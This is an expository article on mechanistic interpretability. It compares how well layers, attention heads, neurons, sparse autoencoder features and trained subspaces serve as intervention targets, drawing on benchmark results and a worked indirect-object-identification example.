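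The label matters because the same layer can have several dictionaries, even from one publisher. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each autoencoder trained on a base model has a second version adapted to the chat model. The collection also includes auxiliary models that cover several layers, such as cross-layer transcoders. A single layer number can't fully describe their location.

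The circuit-tracer library builds attribution graphs from transcoders and lets users intervene on the features in them. The user chooses a set of transcoders when loading the model, then refers to a feature by its layer, token position and feature index. These values identify a feature only within the chosen set, so anyone repeating the experiment also needs to know which transcoders the user loaded.

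Learned features have become a standard part of these tools. SAELens added support for temporal sparse autoencoders in October 2025, according to its *Releases* (2025). Neuronpedia's list of updates (2026) includes Gemma Scope 2 and nnsight in January 2026 and circuit tracing with attention in April. Researchers can now combine several of these libraries in one experiment, so it is more important that an address means the same thing in each.

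### Agents that choose the target

Some recent tools let a language model run the experiment. nnsight's developers added a guide of about 1,800 lines for AI agents, with examples and common mistakes, and the current version offers installable instructions for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Without up-to-date instructions, an agent that learned the older syntax might write `output[0]` and change the wrong activations with no error.

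NeuronScope, a program built on TransformerLens, lets an agent ask which components produced an output without writing TransformerLens code. It returns a ranked list of components. In an example from Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server*, layer 8, head 11 contributes about 2.9 to the predicted token, and layer 10, head 7 contributes about −1.5. An agent could use the list to decide which heads to patch next.

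NeuronScope limits the agent's choice by pairing each kind of target with a method in advance. It ranks attention heads by direct logit attribution and MLP neurons by the size of their activation at the last token. But activation alone barely predicted the effect of removing channels in Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests on InceptionV1, so an agent that patched only the top-ranked neurons could easily miss the important ones.

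There are few published measurements of how well agents choose targets. One could test an agent on a model whose mechanism is already known, such as the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied, and count how often the agent finds the right components and how many runs it needs. The test would also have to fix the intervention method in advance, because they found that the correct circuit for that model depended on the method.

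## Comparing resolutions on the same task

Current libraries let a researcher patch a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a learned feature with a few lines of code, so the choice of which to study rarely depends on the software. Researchers have compared these targets experimentally, and their results partly conflict.

A fair comparison uses the same model, task and score, and changes only the target or only the method. Suppose one team selects 50 learned features with integrated gradients, and another selects 50 neurons by how active they are. The features may do better only because activation is a poor guide to importance, as it was for InceptionV1's channels. Comparing the targets requires selecting both the features and the neurons with the same method.

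### Faithfulness and size

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Newer comparisons also subtract a baseline:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the output measure when only the circuit C runs normally, m(M) is the measure for the full model, and m(∅) is the baseline, measured with every component ablated. If these values are 3, 4 and 1, faithfulness is (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 67%, compared with 75% if the baseline isn't subtracted. Subtracting it matters because a fully ablated model may already score one answer higher, and that difference shouldn't be attributed to the circuit.

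A larger circuit usually scores higher on faithfulness because less of the model is ablated. The whole model is a circuit with a faithfulness of 100%, although calling it a circuit explains nothing. Similarly, a layer contains all of its neurons. Comparisons between resolutions therefore have to control for circuit size.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, do this by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. They then calculate two scores, where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a fraction k of the connections:

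CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) favors circuits that make the right answer more likely, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) favors circuits that behave like the full model, so 0 is best. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 140%, the 40 points above 100% improve its CPR but worsen its CMD.

The benchmark puts different targets on one scale by converting them all into connections. A whole component counts as all its outgoing connections, and a neuron, meaning one of the component's output values, counts as an equal share of them. For example, if an MLP has 100 outgoing connections and 768 output values, including the whole MLP adds 100 to the circuit's size, and including one output value adds 100/768, or about 0.13.

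### Components against connections

The benchmark's circuit track covers four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching on whole components and on connections, which changes the target while holding the method fixed. These are some of the CMD scores, with randomly chosen circuits for comparison:

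| Task and model | Random | Components | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Connections did better than heads on every task and model. Part of the gap comes from the size rule, since a circuit that can only include whole heads must count all of a head's connections even if it needs just one. The result shows that connections describe the behaviour more compactly, but heads can still be a reasonable place to start a search.

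The other score, CPR, can reverse the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the same benchmark, alongside the original CPR scores. On the colour questions with Llama 3.1 8B, attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 1.87 on components and at most 1.05 on connections. The component circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, so they are useful for finding what helps the model answer but describe the model poorly.

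More exact measurements don't guarantee a better circuit. On the IOI task, patching each connection directly gave the best CMD for GPT-2 Small, 0.02 (lower is better). For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it gave 0.49, compared with 0.15 for the gradient estimate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for direct patching because it is slower, and they note that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many connections together.

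### Subspaces, neurons and learned features for a known concept

The benchmark's causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might represent the 1 that it carries from the units to the tens. To test this, a researcher takes the values of the proposed target from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and patches them into the run on 17 + 25. If the target represents the carried 1 and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such patches that give the predicted answer.

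Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace for the hypothesis, with four other targets. For neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features, they trained a mask that switches each candidate on or off. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The fourth target was the whole activation vector. Averages across layers include:

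| Target | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 | Continent of a city, Llama 3.1 | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 | Carried 1, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained subspace | 77 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Neurons | 63 | 68 | 47 | 33 |
| Principal components | 52 | 62 | 37 | 32 |
| Autoencoder features | 51 | 64 | 38 | 32 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 53 | 35 | 29 |

The researchers concluded that distributed alignment search performed best and that autoencoder features were no better than neurons. Their full results support both conclusions, with small exceptions. Distributed alignment search had the best average in 19 of 20 combinations of task, model and variable, all except the carried 1 in Gemma 2. Neurons had a higher average than autoencoder features in all 16 combinations that included both, by 1 to 14 points. If we compare only the best layer for each, the features score one point higher than neurons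 in three combinations.

Only the comparison between neurons and learned features holds the method fixed, because the same kind of mask selected both. Distributed alignment search uses the hypothesis both to construct and to select its directions, so its lead reflects both a more flexible target and more supervision. The researchers treat its performance as an upper benchmark for unsupervised methods.

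Patching the whole vector worked badly on average but sometimes very well in one layer. On the easy science questions, patching it in the best layer transferred the answer 100% of the time in both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, while the trained subspace reached 94% and 99%. A coarse target is enough when a location carries only the information of interest, but it fails when the location also carries information that should stay the same.

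*RAVEL* (2024) tests this kind of separation by measuring whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing the others. It compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and the best was a version of distributed alignment search trained on several objectives at once. The larger benchmark includes part of *RAVEL*, with half the prompts asking about the patched attribute and half about another. Replacing the whole vector replaces everything the model represents about a city, so it should give the predicted answer only on prompts about the patched attribute, or roughly half the time. It averaged between 45% and 53%.

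Adding non-linear functions to distributed alignment search during training produced higher scores in the 2025 competition. In Llama 3.1, the average rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. The simpler of the two versions did not improve the score for the carried 1, with 53% compared with 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible functions can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, because the function can learn to compute it. The higher scores therefore need further checks before they count as better explanations.

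### Circuits of neurons and circuits of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that learned features could explain a model's behavior with far fewer components than neurons could. They studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, then used the same gradient-based search on features and neurons. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

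The two counts aren't quite equivalent, because the feature circuits could also include error nodes, which hold whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. One error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the MLPs and attention outputs did limited damage, but removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

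A circuit small enough to read may also explain little. To describe agreement across a clause such as "that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for inclusion until 86 nodes remained. Some features in this circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the boundary of the clause and help move that information to its end. This account is sensible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

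In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion about neurons. Earlier work had used the coordinates of each MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the values in the MLP's expanded middle step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

They suggest that the difference arises because the MLP applies a ReLU-like function to each middle value separately, which encourages individual values to take on their own roles during training. The output weights then mix these values. In GPT-2 Small, one active neuron in the middle step can change all 768 output coordinates, so a single target before the output weights becomes hundreds after them.

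With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with another attribution method, RelP, which holds some of the model's non-linear factors fixed when computing gradients. For example, Llama's MLPs multiply a value x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP treats that factor as a constant. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on the original model. Ablating those neurons also removed nearly all of the behaviour, a property called completeness.

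They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. On most of their 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. They still consider the full circuits too large for people to interpret easily.

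### Removing and steering concepts

A target can also be judged by how well it supports a change to the model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions, read examples of what activated each, and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in both jobs:

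| Ablation | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

An ideal classifier would score about 50% on gender. The neurons did worse even though the researchers selected them using balanced data, which the people reading the features did not have. The researchers had also planned to choose neurons by reading them, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

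The experiment removed equal numbers of features and neurons, but if a behaviour depends on about 100 features or well over 1,000 neurons, removing 55 neurons is a much smaller intervention than removing 55 features. The neurons were also output coordinates, which did badly in Arora and colleagues' circuits. The experiment shows that learned features helped people find and remove an unwanted signal, but it doesn't show how well a larger set of MLP neurons would have worked.

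*AxBench* (2025) tests the opposite operation, adding a concept to a model's writing. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a 0 on any of them gives 0. The main finding is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, with prompting the model to include the concept working best.

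Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of this in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that the features had poor labels. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts that users had tagged "baseball" and seldom active in others. Steering with the best-matching features performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but worse than prompting.

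Jørgensen and Hansen's test was easier than *AxBench* in some ways. *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, while they chose a strength for each. They also kept only common tags with close matches, and prompting improved on these concepts too. But steering had mostly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that the labels were right. Most of the remaining gap came from fluency and instruction following, and the researchers describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

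### Why the results disagree

Marks and colleagues used the same four kinds of sentence as Arora and colleagues, so the task can't explain the disagreement about circuits. The models differed, but Arora and colleagues also tested output coordinates in Llama and found that, as in Pythia, circuits of output coordinates had to be far larger than circuits of features. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the location of the neurons, and to a smaller extent from the attribution method.

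In the causal variable track, the scoring method is a better explanation than location for why neurons matched learned features, since the neurons there were mostly coordinates of the residual stream. A circuit comparison counts every neuron, so a direction spread over 300 coordinates counts as 300 neurons but only one learned feature. The causal variable score ignores how many neurons a mask selects, so there is no penalty for selecting all 300. Learned features can therefore be a more compact description without being a more accurate place to intervene.

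Supervision explains part of the steering results. Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels, so *AxBench* partly measured how well its features were chosen. But Mueller and colleagues also used labelled examples to select autoencoder features in their benchmark, and those features still did no better than neurons. Better selection can't help if no small group of the autoencoder's features separates the concept.

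The remaining possible explanation is the quality of the dictionary. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations they described, while Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features from published dictionaries only 8 times as wide. A better dictionary might have kept features ahead of neurons, although Arora and colleagues report similar conclusions for two Gemma models with different autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen found that autoencoders with few and with many active features steered about equally well, so sparsity alone probably doesn't explain the poor steering results. None of these studies varied only the quality of the dictionary, so its effect is still uncertain.

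### Choosing by goal

In their 2024 survey of targets, Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing a target based on what the researcher wants to learn. To localize a behaviour, researchers can test layers, which are few enough for even slow methods, or test neurons and heads one by one without a hypothesis. Subspaces suit researchers who have a hypothesis and data that isolates it, while learned features suit those who want an explanation without starting from a hypothesis. The survey predates most of these comparisons, and their results support its advice with some changes.

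The perfect scores for whole vectors in some layers show that researchers can use a coarse target to find where information is, but not how the model represents it. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about layers in their survey. They also recommend layers for editing a model, but that recommendation has weaker support, since causal tracing effects barely predicted where edits to GPT-J worked best. When neurons are the target, those in the middle of the MLP are a better choice than those at its output.

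The benchmark results strongly support using subspaces to test a hypothesis, but a failure is hard to interpret. In Gemma 2, scores for the carried 1 were at chance for every target. The model may not use a carried 1, or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures. Gemma also splits numbers into separate digits, unlike Llama, so the researchers may have looked at the wrong tokens. Flexible non-linear methods need stronger controls because they are less likely to fail, which makes their successes less informative.

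The main evidence for using learned features without a starting hypothesis is what people have found with them. Marks and colleagues grouped thousands of contexts automatically and computed a circuit for each group. One group seemed to contain a single behaviour, continuing a sequence such as "A3 … A" with "4", but in its circuit some features copied the 3 and others supplied the next number. The researchers did not have to hypothesise either part in advance.

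Neurons have since become a serious alternative. They require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and language models can describe them automatically. Arora and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible from neurons before turning to a learned dictionary. This seems sensible inside MLPs, but it doesn't apply to the residual stream, where the model doesn't apply a function to each coordinate separately.

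### A worked choice: the subject of a sentence

Suppose a researcher asks where GPT-2 Small stores the subject of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model needs this information to avoid repeating "John". The question is too vague to determine a target, because the model could store the subject's name ("John") or the name's position in the opening list (second).

The researcher should first use a coarse target to find the location. Patching the residual stream at each of 12 layers and 14 tokens takes 168 runs for a pair of prompts. If the other prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", the effect should begin at that name, the only token that differs. It should move to the last token once attention heads have copied the information there. The heads worth testing are in the layers where it moves.

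For this task, earlier researchers had identified four such heads, which make the subject less likely as the answer. Three other prompts can separate the two kinds of information. To see what each should do, suppose the name contributes 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" and the position contributes 2. Each contribution changes sign when a patch makes it wrong for the original sentence:

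| Prompt that supplies the patch | What changes | Predicted logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | Nothing | 3 |
| "When John and Mary went …, John gave …" | Position | −1 |
| "When John and Mary went …, Mary gave …" | Name | 1 |
| "When Mary and John went …, Mary gave …" | Both | −3 |

Mueller and colleagues fitted a model of this form to GPT-2 Small's actual outputs, then measured how well patches to each target matched its predictions. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

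| Target | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Neurons in the heads' outputs | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Trained subspace | 2.20 | 2.08 |

With whole heads, the best division assigned the name to head 10 in layer 8 and the position to the other three heads. A researcher who only wants to know which heads are involved could stop there. The lower errors for neurons suggest that the heads carry a mixture of information, which is a reason to use a finer target.

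How much finer the resolution should be depends on the variable. For the position, the trained subspace improves on neurons by only 0.02, so a set of neurons, which requires no learned directions, is probably enough. For the name, the subspace lowers the error from 2.35 to 2.08, which is a reason to train one. Even then, the typical error is about 1.4 logits (the square root of 2.08), so the account is incomplete.

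The researcher should check the chosen subspace on names not in its training data. Patched activations should also stay within their usual range, and a subspace trained in the same way for a false hypothesis should do worse. If the advantage over whole heads disappears on new names, the subspace has probably overfitted to the training examples, and the researcher should go back to patching whole heads.

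A researcher would also have reason to choose a coarser target if patching each head alone had little effect but patching a whole layer's attention output had a large one. Since heads can compensate for one another, the researcher would then patch groups of heads together before dividing any of them further.
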